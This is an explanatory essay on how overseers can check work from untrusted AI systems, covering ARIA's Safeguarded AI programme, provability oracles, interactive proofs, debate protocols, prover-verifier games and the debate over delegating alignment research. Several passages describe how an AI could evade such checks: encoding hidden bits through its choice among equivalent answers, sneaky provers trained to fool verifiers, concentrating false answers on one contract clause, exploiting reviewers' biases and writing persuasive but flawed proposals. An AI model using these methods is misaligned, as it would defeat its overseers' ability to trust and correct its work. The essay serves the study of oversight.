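The overseer can safely accept a model from an untrusted AI if the AI proves that the model allows everything allowed by a model she already trusts. The AI may therefore raise the wind limit in the drone's model from 1 metre to 1.5, but not lower it. Similarly, the overseer can accept a specification that provably implies her own.

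### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest practical test of these ideas was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, known as davidad, launched it in 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

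Dalrymple cancelled a competition to choose a team to train specialised AI systems. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million from this work to its software tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let existing projects finish.

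ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. They cover subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is an adviser. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Energy, transport and medical devices remain long-term aims, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

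ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to a failure to model the physical world. Still, the programme now focuses on software, where even Dickson thinks formal verification is useful. Ammann also acknowledges in the plan that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests more heavily on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people examine them.

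### An AI that may only prove theorems

We could avoid the problem of modelling the world by asking an AI only about mathematics. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky imagines a conversation between Alice, who wants to build a safe AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to cause harm. Alice adds restrictions until people choose the theorem, the AI outputs a proof in standard set theory, and a verifier reports only 1 or 0 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this design might be safe, but says it is now useless.

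The verifier hides the proof because there are many ways to write one, and the AI could use its choice to send a message. Ammann considers the same danger for AI-written plans. If a delivery problem has 1,024 equally good routes, an AI that picks one can send ten bits of information. She suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only one, so that the AI can only give that solution or refuse.

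A 1 means that the theorem has a proof. Yudkowsky's AI can also refuse to supply a proof, so a 0 means only that it didn't supply one.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* extends the method from theorems to every problem in NP, since the verifier can check the certificate for a "yes" answer and then discard it. To factor 8,051, the overseer could ask whether it has a factor from 2 to 45, and then whether it has one from 46 to 89. Only the second answer can be "yes". She could keep dividing the range until she reached 83, without reading anything the AI wrote. If both answers were "no", she would know that the AI had withheld a factor, because a composite number always has a factor between 2 and its square root.

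If the overseer wanted a program instead, she could build it one bit at a time in the same way. But many programs might meet her specification, and by refusing to answer some of her questions, the AI could influence which one she got.

Alice suggests asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world, meaning how it would protect people from other, more dangerous AI systems. Alice says the oracle could put mathematics far ahead. Bob replies that in his own field, the theory of safe AI, researchers rarely know which theorem they want to prove. Most of their work is finding the right statement, so the oracle would have put them only a week or a month ahead. If it could also suggest theorems, it might help much more, but Bob worries that it could hide a trap in the design the theorem is about.

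*Relevant limited AI*, a companion article, notes that nobody has yet stated a plan that could save the world using only the knowledge of which theorems have proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro's programme suggests some candidate theorems, such as that nobody can log in to a certain computer without a valid password. Stating this theorem would require describing the computer in the language of set theory, including any part of the hardware that an attacker might use.

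## Interactive proofs and debate: questioning the generator

The AI in Yudkowsky's dialogue can only supply a proof or refuse. In an interactive proof, the overseer asks the generator a series of questions, usually chosen at random, and accepts its claim only if the answers pass her checks. This lets her check some claims that have no known short certificate. Several research groups are trying to extend the method to claims that depend on human judgement.

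### A model that proves its own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to find greatest common divisors and to prove to a fixed checker that their answers were correct. In one example, the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. Its certificate is the pair 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

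The checker tests whether the answer divides both numbers and whether the certificate produces the answer. Without either test, the model could get a wrong answer accepted:

| Answer | Divides 212 and 159? | Can a certificate produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | yes | yes, 212 − 159 |
| 1 | yes | no, every combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53 |
| 106 | no | yes, 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 |
| 51 | no | no |

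The models had 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and worked with numbers up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues compared several ways of training them:

| Training | Right answers | Answers the checker accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none, since the model gave no proofs |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples, then rewards from the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
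| Examples that also show the working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The working consisted of the first few steps of Euclid's method. Models trained on it also proved some answers that needed more steps than the examples had shown, so they hadn't merely learned to copy the method. Training with rewards needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed sometimes, because it learns only from attempts that the checker accepts. The run with rewards took just over a month, while each run with the working took about 75 minutes.

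The checker's soundness doesn't depend on these percentages. The checker rejects every wrong answer, for every pair of numbers, even if the generator has read the checker's code and has unlimited computing power. The 96 per cent is an average over 1,000 test pairs for one kind of model, and might be lower for a different mix of numbers. The overseer would then reject more answers, but still wouldn't accept a wrong one. By contrast, someone who uses the model in the first row knows that about 2 answers in 1,000 are wrong, but not which ones.

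Each of these models can do only one task, and somebody first has to design a sound checker for it.

### What questions and coin tosses add

The proof about 212 and 159 is a single message, so it is an ordinary certificate. Amit and colleagues' theory also covers checkers that ask questions, and these checkers can do more than ones that only read a certificate.

Suppose a generator claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. If they were the same, the generator could prove it by supplying the relabelling. No known form of short certificate works for every pair of different networks. But the overseer can toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two, relabel its points at random, and ask the generator which network she started with. If the networks are different, a capable generator can always tell. If they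 are the same, the copy could equally well have come from either, so the generator has to guess, and its chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds out of 20 is about one in a million.

The coin tosses are essential because if the generator could predict all the questions, it could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the overseer would be reading a fixed certificate again. She must also keep each toss secret for as long as knowing it would help the generator cheat, which in this example is until the generator has answered.

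The questions that an overseer can settle this way form a class called IP, for "interactive proof". Her work must be fast, in the sense used to define P and NP, but the generator may have unlimited computing power. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes IP as the counterpart of NP for an overseer who accepts a small chance of error. As Woodcock and colleagues recount, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP is the same as a class called PSPACE. This means that if a computer can answer a question with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, a powerful generator can convince a weak overseer of the answer in a reasonably short conversation. Such questions include those that alternate between "there is" and "for all", such as whether one player can force a win in a long game.

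The main technique is to turn the question into arithmetic and ask about random numbers. Suppose a formula gives a value for every setting of 50 switches, each 0 or 1, and the generator claims to know the total of these values. The overseer can't add them up herself, because there are more than a quadrillion. A version with two switches, x and y, shows what she can do instead. If the formula is x + 2y + 4xy, the four values are 0, 1, 2 and 7, which add up to 10. Suppose the generator claims the total is 11.

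1. The overseer asks for a formula that gives the total for each value of x. The correct one is 6x + 2, which gives 2 when x is 0 and 8 when x is 1. These add up to 10, so the generator has to send something else, such as 7x + 2.
2. She picks a random number for x, say 5. The generator's formula gives 37, though the correct total for x = 5 is 32. The generator now has to defend 37.
3. She asks for a formula in y, with x fixed at 5. The correct one is 22y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 32. The generator needs 37, so it sends 27y + 5.
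4. She picks a random number for y, say 3. The generator's formula gives 86. She puts x = 5 and y = 3 into the original formula, gets 71, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so each false formula gives the correct value for at most one number. If the overseer picks at random from a million numbers, the generator has at most a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection at each switch. With 50 switches and a formula that contains no squares or higher powers, she asks 50 questions, does one calculation with the original formula, and is fooled at most 0.005 per cent of the time.

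### When there is no formula

The overseer set a switch to 5, although a real switch can only be 0 or 1. This worked because the formula gives a value for any number, so the same step isn't available for a human judgement, which doesn't come with a formula.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. Somebody has to judge every passage to find out whether the contract is good, which is too expensive to do for each contract the model writes in training. A lawyer can judge clause 5 or clause 6, but there is no clause between them for the overseer to ask about. The same problem arises if the answer depends on a large database, such as the web.

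Computer scientists model the lawyer or the database as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. A result "relativizes" if it still holds when both parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Shamir's theorem doesn't relativize. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute considers results about interactive proofs irrelevant to AI safety unless they relativize.

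### Two generators

One solution is to add a second generator that argues against the first. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it "debate". They showed that a judge who listens to two opposing debaters can also settle every question in PSPACE, and this result does relativize.

Their theory allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted an honest debater to need only about as much computation as it takes to solve the problem directly. In their simplest protocol, debater A claims that a long computation has a certain result, and debater B disputes it. A must give the state of the computation at its halfway point. B then chooses one of the halves, A gives the state at the middle of that half, and so on until a single step is left for the judge to check.

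Suppose a contract has 1,024 clauses and the computation counts the bad ones. A says there are three, but there are four (clauses 90, 350, 701 and 900), and A is hiding clause 701.

| A's claim about the count | Correct count | B's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 after clause 512 | 2 | clauses 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 after clause 768 | 3 | clauses 513 to 768 |
| 2 after clause 640 | 2 | clauses 641 to 768 |
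| 2 after clause 704 | 3 | clauses 641 to 704 |

After six more answers, A has claimed that the count is 2 after clause 700 and still 2 after clause 701. The judge reads only clause 701 out of the 1,024 clauses, sees that it is bad, and decides for B.

An honest B always wins this dispute. A's count is correct at the start and wrong at the end, so at least one half begins with a correct count and ends with a wrong one, and B can choose that half every time. If A is honest instead, every count is correct, so B can't lead the judge to a faulty step. The judge only has to answer an ordinary question about a real clause, so the method works with any oracle.

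People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed protocols for judgements that are partly random. If the direct computation takes T steps, an honest debater needs a number of steps roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. An honest debater is much more likely to win than a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

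Chen and colleagues think debate's assumptions may be unrealistic. The two AI systems need comparable abilities and a reason to oppose each other, and one of them has to tell the truth. In the contract example, B must know how the judge would rate each clause. If both debaters are copies of a model that misreads clause 701, B won't object to A's count.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) summarises early experiments with language models. In one set, which used debaters with no training in debate, judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single AI argue for an answer, but only a little better than with no AI advice. In another, training the debaters made judges more accurate after debates, but training the single adviser didn't. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how current systems would debate.

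### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail when an honest debater knows that a claim is false but can't find the flaw in the argument for it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a debater can lie without knowing where its own argument goes wrong.

For example, suppose A claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 89. A splits this into two claims, that there is no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. B knows that 83 is a factor, so it disputes the second claim, and after a few more splits the judge has only 83 to check.

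Now suppose the number is the product of two primes of 300 digits each. B can show with a quick test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. A doesn't know the factors either, but it can split the range without them. Each time A does so, B has to guess which half contains the smaller prime, and B needs about a thousand correct guesses in a row to reach that prime.

This is consistent with the guarantee for an honest debater, which assumes the debater has enough time to carry out the disputed computation. Here that computation is a search through about 10³⁰⁰ possible factors, and nobody has enough time for that. B could show the judge the quick test instead of attacking A's argument, but in other disputes B may have no such alternative.

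In 2025, the same three researchers proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The first may then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. The estimator only has to give probabilities that its opponent can't improve on, and doesn't have to find the flaw.

The guarantee requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument with a thousand independent steps, all of which must be true, isn't stable. If we lower the probability of each step from 100 to 99.9 per cent, the chance that they are all true falls to 37 per cent. An honest generator with only this kind of argument may therefore fail to convince the judge of a true claim.

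### One generator and a random sample

Chen and colleagues go back to a single generator. They can't cover every computation that uses an oracle, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no interactive proof with one generator can. For example, suppose the overseer wants to know whether the number of bad clauses is odd. A single false judgement changes the answer, so she would have to check every judgement to be sure.

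Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust. For a tolerance ε of 1 per cent, this means that the result stays the same whenever no more than 1 per cent of the oracle's answers are wrong, whichever ones they are. The simplest of their protocols for this case works as follows:

1. The generator does the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It sends the overseer a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record.
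2. It proves, with an existing cryptographic method, that it has a record which matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
3. The overseer picks entries at random, and the generator reveals them with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
4. She puts those questions to the oracle herself and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

The generator has to supply the fingerprint before she makes the random choice. Otherwise, it could wait to see which entries she wants and answer only those truthfully.

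If 1 per cent of the answers are false, an overseer who checks 459 at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false answer, because the probability of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false answers rather than the total number of answers, so 459 checks are enough for ten thousand answers or ten million.

| Share of false answers | Checks for a 99% chance of finding one |
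|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |

If the sample contains no false answers, there may still be a few in the record. Robustness is what makes these harmless.

Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, or 200 for a tolerance of 1 per cent. These checks miss the false answers about 13 per cent of the time, and Chen and colleagues prove only that the overseer accepts a false claim at most half the time. She can lower that limit to about one in a thousand by running the whole exchange ten times with new random choices each time.

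This protocol adds to the trusted base the assumption that the generator can't find two records with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues' other protocols for robust computations don't need this assumption, and are sound even against a generator with unlimited computing power. But they require a longer conversation with the overseer, and the number of checks grows if some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

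They also have a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness. It works if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, so that the overseer can ask about a random number, as she did with the switches. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but computing its value at a random number generally means going through the entire database, and the overseer would need somebody she trusts to do that. Nobody knows how to extend a lawyer's judgement to such a polynomial.

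### Where the generator would choose to err

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement because people make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few answers doesn't mean much. This assumption is reasonable for a question such as whether most readers find a summary clear. If 700 of 1,000 readers say yes, up to 199 false answers wouldn't change the majority.

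Strictly speaking, even a majority vote isn't robust, because the definition covers every possible input and some summary might get 501 votes to 499. The overseer can fix this by demanding a margin, much as Christiano suggested asking for a taller pile of sand. If the generator must show that at least 60 per cent of the recorded answers are yes, and no more than 1 per cent of the record is false, then at least 59 per cent of the true answers are yes. However, the overseer would have to reject summaries that won narrowly.

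The paper's own example of the contract is harder to fit, because the aim is to verify that every passage is correct. If one clause out of 10,000 would ruin the client, the result depends on a single judgement, and 459 random checks have less than a 5 per cent chance of including it. A margin doesn't help, because the overseer can't accept even one such clause.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well against random errors. Suppose five lawyers judge each of 1,000 clauses, the majority decides, and the contract passes only if every clause does. If each of the 5,000 answers has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one clause gets the wrong verdict is only about 1 per cent.

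To hide one bad clause, a generator would concentrate its false answers on that clause. If all five lawyers would reject it, falsifying three of their answers, or 0.06 per cent of the record, is enough to reverse the verdict. With 459 checks, the overseer would catch this about a quarter of the time. Checking all five answers for each clause she picks would be worse, because 459 checks would then cover only about 92 clauses and include the bad one about 9 per cent of the time. The contract would be robust to 1 per cent of false answers only if overturning any verdict required falsifying more than 1 per cent of the record. With 1,000 clauses, asking more lawyers about each one can't achieve this, because the answers about any one clause make up only 0.1 per cent of the record.

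Some computations also contain one question that all the others depend on. Suppose the first question is which country's law governs the contract. If the generator answers it falsely, it can answer all the later questions truthfully, but about the wrong country's law. Chen and colleagues' definition accounts for this by letting one false answer change the questions that follow, so a computation with such a question isn't robust. The overseer can judge that question herself if she notices it, but she may not know which question matters most.

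Averages fit the method better, because one false answer among thousands barely changes them. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider an auditor who checks a developer's claim about a model, such as the share of its answers that are harmless. To detect an error of size g in the claim, she has to judge about 1/g² answers if she works alone, but only about 1/g with the developer's help. For an error of 5 percentage points, that is 400 judgements alone or 20 with help, ignoring constant factors.

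Couteau and colleagues also allow for honest disagreement. An auditor and a developer may follow the same instructions and still classify an answer differently, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the developer lied. If they disagree on 2 per cent of answers, the method can still detect an error of 5 points, but the auditor must make about 500 judgements instead of 20. At 2.5 per cent, the method no longer provides a guarantee, and people often disagree more than that about what counts as harmful.

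The auditor's own mistakes are another difficulty. The classical theory treats the overseer as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, but a tired lawyer makes mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list biased judgement as an unsolved problem for debate, since a debater could steer towards questions that judges usually get wrong. A single generator could exploit the same bias. If lawyers consistently overlook a certain trick, the record can be accurate in stating that they would approve the clause. Random checks would then confirm that answer, even if five lawyers were asked.

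Nobody has yet shown how many real tasks are robust enough. Chen and colleagues' paper is entirely theoretical, and they call for experiments to find out. Their overseer also needs a description of the whole computation, even though she is too weak to carry it out. She has to know which questions to ask about the contract and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a similar protocol could work for a task she doesn't know how to do at all.

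## Solutions and research proposals written in prose

An overseer who doesn't know how to do a task can ask the generator to explain its answer in ordinary prose. The explanation serves as the certificate, and the reader is the checker. Readers get tired, skip steps and tend to trust confident writing, so nobody can prove that this checker is sound. Researchers have instead tried to measure how often readers make mistakes, and to train generators to write explanations that are easier to check.

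### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They credit the idea to Anil and colleagues (2021), who tested it on toy problems. They call a solution "legible" if a reader would spot any error in it.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a large model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible, though the answers were still right. The paper reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones.

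Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which had used about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training. Each round had two stages:

1. They trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover on different problems, telling it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

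Both models started over each round, so only the verifier's training examples changed. A trick that fooled one verifier became a training example for the next, and the sneaky prover had to find a new trick.

The errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler. In the first round, one solution subtracted 110 from 150 and got 33. A later one answered a problem about two flatmates who paint 1,150 square feet of wall and split the cost, with paint at $50 a gallon and 400 square feet to the gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to 4 gallons and charges each flatmate $100. Every step is right except the division, which should give 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate pays $75.

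To test whether people also benefited, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid judges 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements. By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and many more of them were right. But training for right answers alone improved accuracy about twice as much. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

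One proposal is to let one model solve a problem however it likes and have a second model turn the result into a readable solution. This would suit an overseer who wants a certificate, because she needs to know whether the argument works, not how the first model found it.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten judges did worse on sneaky solutions from later rounds. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. If the finding is right, the training that makes an honest model's errors easier to catch also produces a dishonest model whose errors are harder to catch, and the overseer may not know which one she has.

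### Soundness against similar models only

A checker for greatest common divisors rejects every wrong answer, whoever supplies it. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness more narrowly. Their verifier must reject wrong solutions from any prover of the same class as the helpful one, meaning models of the same size and design, trained in the same way. They wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a particular kind, so the verifier only has to withstand the kind of model that people consult. Meeting this definition doesn't guarantee that the verifier will reject wrong solutions from later models.

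Kirchner and colleagues couldn't establish even this much. They prove that a stable outcome of the game gives perfect soundness and completeness, but the proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and it doesn't show how to reach that outcome with real neural networks. In practice, they trained new sneaky provers against each verifier, with three kinds of reward, and measured how long each took to succeed. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, though a longer attack or a different method might have. They acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete.

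When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into padding. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other training settings would have fixed both problems.

The verifier could also learn to recognise a style of writing instead of checking the mathematics. Under one of the reward schemes, the helpful and sneaky provers came to write in different styles, so a verifier could do well by telling the styles apart. A sneaky prover that copied the helpful style would then fool it.

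Training also requires problems with known answers. Software marked a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, even if the argument was bad. For problems without known answers, the method relies on legible writing carrying over from training, which Kirchner and colleagues didn't test.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, starts with a reviewer who questions a fixed model about a fixed claim. The reviewer may make mistakes, and the paper keeps two weaknesses apart. Write q for the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly, and c for the smallest chance that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every check she botches passes, so a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most

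1 − c(1 − q).

The verifier rejects the claim the first time a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed that the chance of accepting a false claim is below a limit she chose in advance. This guarantee holds even if the model adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

For example, suppose the model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The reviewer can pick a random column r of 0s and 1s and check that A(Br) equals Cr, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, this exposes the error at least half the time, so q is one half. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 1 per cent, she needs this many checks:

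| Chance that she botches a check | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance that a true claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 100% |
| 1% | 7 | 93% |
| 5% | 8 | 66% |
| 10% | 8 | 43% |

The reviewer's mistakes hardly change the number of checks, but each extra check is another chance for her to reject a true claim by accident. In a long review, she may therefore avoid accepting false claims only by rejecting nearly every claim.

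In the paper's main example, a conference organizer checks a schedule for conflicts by drawing requirements at random, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap". If one of 100 requirements fails, even an organizer who makes no mistakes needs 299 draws to bring the risk of missing it below 5 per cent, so she would do better to check the whole list once. Random checks help most when a single check can expose an error anywhere in the answer, as in the multiplication example.

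The paper also lets her follow her suspicions, as long as she mixes in random checks with a probability fixed beforehand. If half of her questions are random and the rest follow up on the model's answers, the guaranteed chance of exposing a false claim in each round is half what it would be if all her questions were random.

For a long argument in prose, q and c seem hard to estimate, and the paper leaves that to whoever applies the method. The value of c also has to hold for whatever the model writes, and a misleading model would try to write something that makes the checker check it wrongly. The paper shows that several small checks can work where one large check fails, but this result depends on figures for effort and fatigue that the paper assumes and doesn't measure.

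Experiments with people give some reason for caution. The paper cites a 2020 study by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, explanations from language models helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

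In the paper's tests, a second language model reviewed the first model's answers to two sets of difficult exam questions. Answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. The reviewer rejected most of the wrong answers that the first model was instructed to defend. No people took part, so the tests don't show how often a human reviewer would make mistakes.

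### Leike's case for delegating research

Suppose the overseer wants a plan for alignment, which means making a powerful AI system do what people intend. Unlike with an exam question, she has no answer key, and she may not be able to say exactly what a good plan would have to achieve.

Jan Leike hopes to hand much of alignment research to AI. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he argues that people don't have to solve the whole problem themselves. They can build a system good enough to help them find better techniques. This works only if they can judge the techniques it finds. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims that they can, because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and people can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one.

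Leike doesn't expect people to do all the evaluating alone. In one experiment he describes, people found modestly more flaws in summaries when a language model gave them written critiques. To measure such help on harder tasks, he suggests planting a flaw in a real answer, then showing reviewers either the original or the altered version, with or without an AI assistant. An audience member pointed out that the altered version might look unnatural, so the assistant could pick it out without understanding what was wrong. Leike agreed that this could be hard to avoid.

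Leike imagines a ladder of tasks. People can judge first-level tasks by themselves, second-level tasks with an assistant trained only on first-level tasks, and so on upwards. Reviewing a large program is a second-level task if the assistant can find the bugs for people to confirm. He thinks even the second level would be valuable, because it would give people alignment research free of any flaw they could confirm once someone pointed it out.

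Proposals aren't labeled by how hard they are to judge. Leike calls this one of the core difficulties. He worries that an AI system might be better than its overseers at recognizing tasks they can't judge, and could then act on those tasks without effective oversight.

He also anticipates the objection that AI systems would learn to write proposals that look good but contain a fundamental flaw. He answers that if good alignment research were as hard to recognise as to produce, human researchers would be stuck too. Whoever had the right idea couldn't convince anyone else, so researchers would each have to think of it independently.

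Researchers' ability to persuade one another is weaker evidence than it looks that they could judge an AI's proposals. One commenter on Leike's post observes that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking safe when they aren't. Readers of human proposals also rely partly on the writers' good faith. Researchers' judgement can therefore be good enough for ordinary purposes even if it would fail against an AI that had trained on it.

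Another commenter thinks people already persuade one another too easily, and cites the history of philosophy and cryptography. Someone replied that recognising a good cipher, or a successful attack on one, is still easier than inventing it. The first commenter answered with the example of AES, a widely used cipher that nobody has yet proved secure, and guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher.

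### Properties that nobody thinks to check

John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* draws the opposite lesson from shopping. He writes that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it worse than it should be in some way he hadn't noticed. For example, his desk and screen might hold his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, his neck hurts hours later, and it takes some investigation to connect the two. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a fault that doesn't affect what people buy.

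He expects the same when people delegate alignment research, with proposals that do well on whatever people know to look for and badly on something important that they don't. In the comments, he suggests they might miss whether a system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, or whether it applies words such as "human" and "dead" to new situations as people would.

Suppose an AI gives Wentworth a formal proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for him, given his long-term values. He could check every step and still not know whether to believe it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. One commenter concluded that theorems about the difficulty of computation have little to do with such cases, because anyone who could write down how to score a refrigerator could score them all and pick the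 best.

Other commenters thought Wentworth was ignoring how well delegation works. People can tell that a bottle is watertight without being able to make one, and popular products often contain clever ideas that the buyer would never have thought of. Wentworth agreed that some properties are easy to check and that people can usually delegate those, but he argued that these properties seldom include everything that matters.

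How bad this is depends on what happens after a mistake. If Wentworth gets a sore neck, he has evidence that his desk is bad and can buy another. One of his critics argued that overseers could similarly learn from the simpler deceptions they catch. If a training method keeps producing systems that deceive people in obvious ways, overseers have a reason to stop using it before it produces a system that deceives them subtly. A second commenter was less hopeful because everything might look fine until the first deception that nobody catches, which could be catastrophic.

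### Easy, or only easier?

Wentworth presents his post as a guess about where he disagrees with Paul Christiano. He thinks Christiano considers checking "easy" in some general sense. Several commenters say this gets Christiano wrong. They think he claims that checking is easier than generating, which could be true even if both are hard. One adds that Christiano thinks it is difficult to tell whether somebody is good at their job. Christiano didn't reply.

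One commenter argues that Wentworth's refrigerator example is weak evidence against the claim that checking is easier than building. The refrigerator may have flaws that Wentworth failed to notice, but noticing them would still be less work than building a better one from scratch. The commenter also thinks that AI progress will force a choice about whether to use AI help with alignment. Once AI systems are twice as capable as people, somebody will have to align systems twice as capable again. It makes sense to use the first systems' help if they are trustworthy, and if they aren't, further research by people alone is unlikely to change much.

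The claim that checking is easier than generating seems to be the right one for deciding who should do the research. But an overseer deciding whether to act on a proposal needs to know how often the proposals she accepts are wrong. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 is sound, and she accepts 90 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 proposals, she accepts 9 of the 10 sound ones and 99 of the 990 unsound ones. An accepted proposal is then about eight times as likely to be sound as one picked at random, but 11 out of every 12 she accepts are unsound. She would be unwise to act on them, even if checking is far easier for her than generating.

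A commenter on Leike's post draws a similar distinction between a strong claim, that people can avoid accepting any bad proposal, and a weaker one, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. The commenter doubts the strong claim but is fairly optimistic about the weaker one. They also consider soundness more important than completeness, because an overseer who misses a good proposal can generate others.

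### Counting the persuasive proposals

The unsound proposals in the example above were not optimized to get past the reviewer. But a generator trained on her approval will learn to write whatever she approves of. Critics of Leike's post consider this the main problem with delegating research, because rewarding proposals for looking good also rewards fooling the reviewer.

One argument uses invented numbers to show why a proposal that looks promising may be very unlikely to work. Of all the strings of 10,000 bits, about a page of text, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ are proposals that a human reviewer would find promising, and 2¹⁰⁰ are proposals that would work. If the generator picks at random from the promising ones, the chance that its proposal works is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Asking for something even more promising doesn't obviously help, so something else has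 to steer the generator towards proposals that work.

More careful review would reduce the number of persuasive failures. The same commenter guesses that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might get past a quick review during training, 2²⁰⁰ might survive a month of Christiano's attention, and 2¹⁵⁰ might survive five years of it. On those figures, failures would still outnumber successes by 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a million billion to one.

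One reply in the thread is that the argument proves too much, because it applies equally to a human researcher. Most of the persuasive pages a person could write are also wrong, but people do sometimes write good ones. The argument's conclusion is also the same for any reviewer who is not almost perfect. The critic answered that a person can trust a proposal because she observed how she arrived at it, and can explain her thinking to others. An AI system may think so differently that it would find it easier to invent a plausible train of thought than to follow one.

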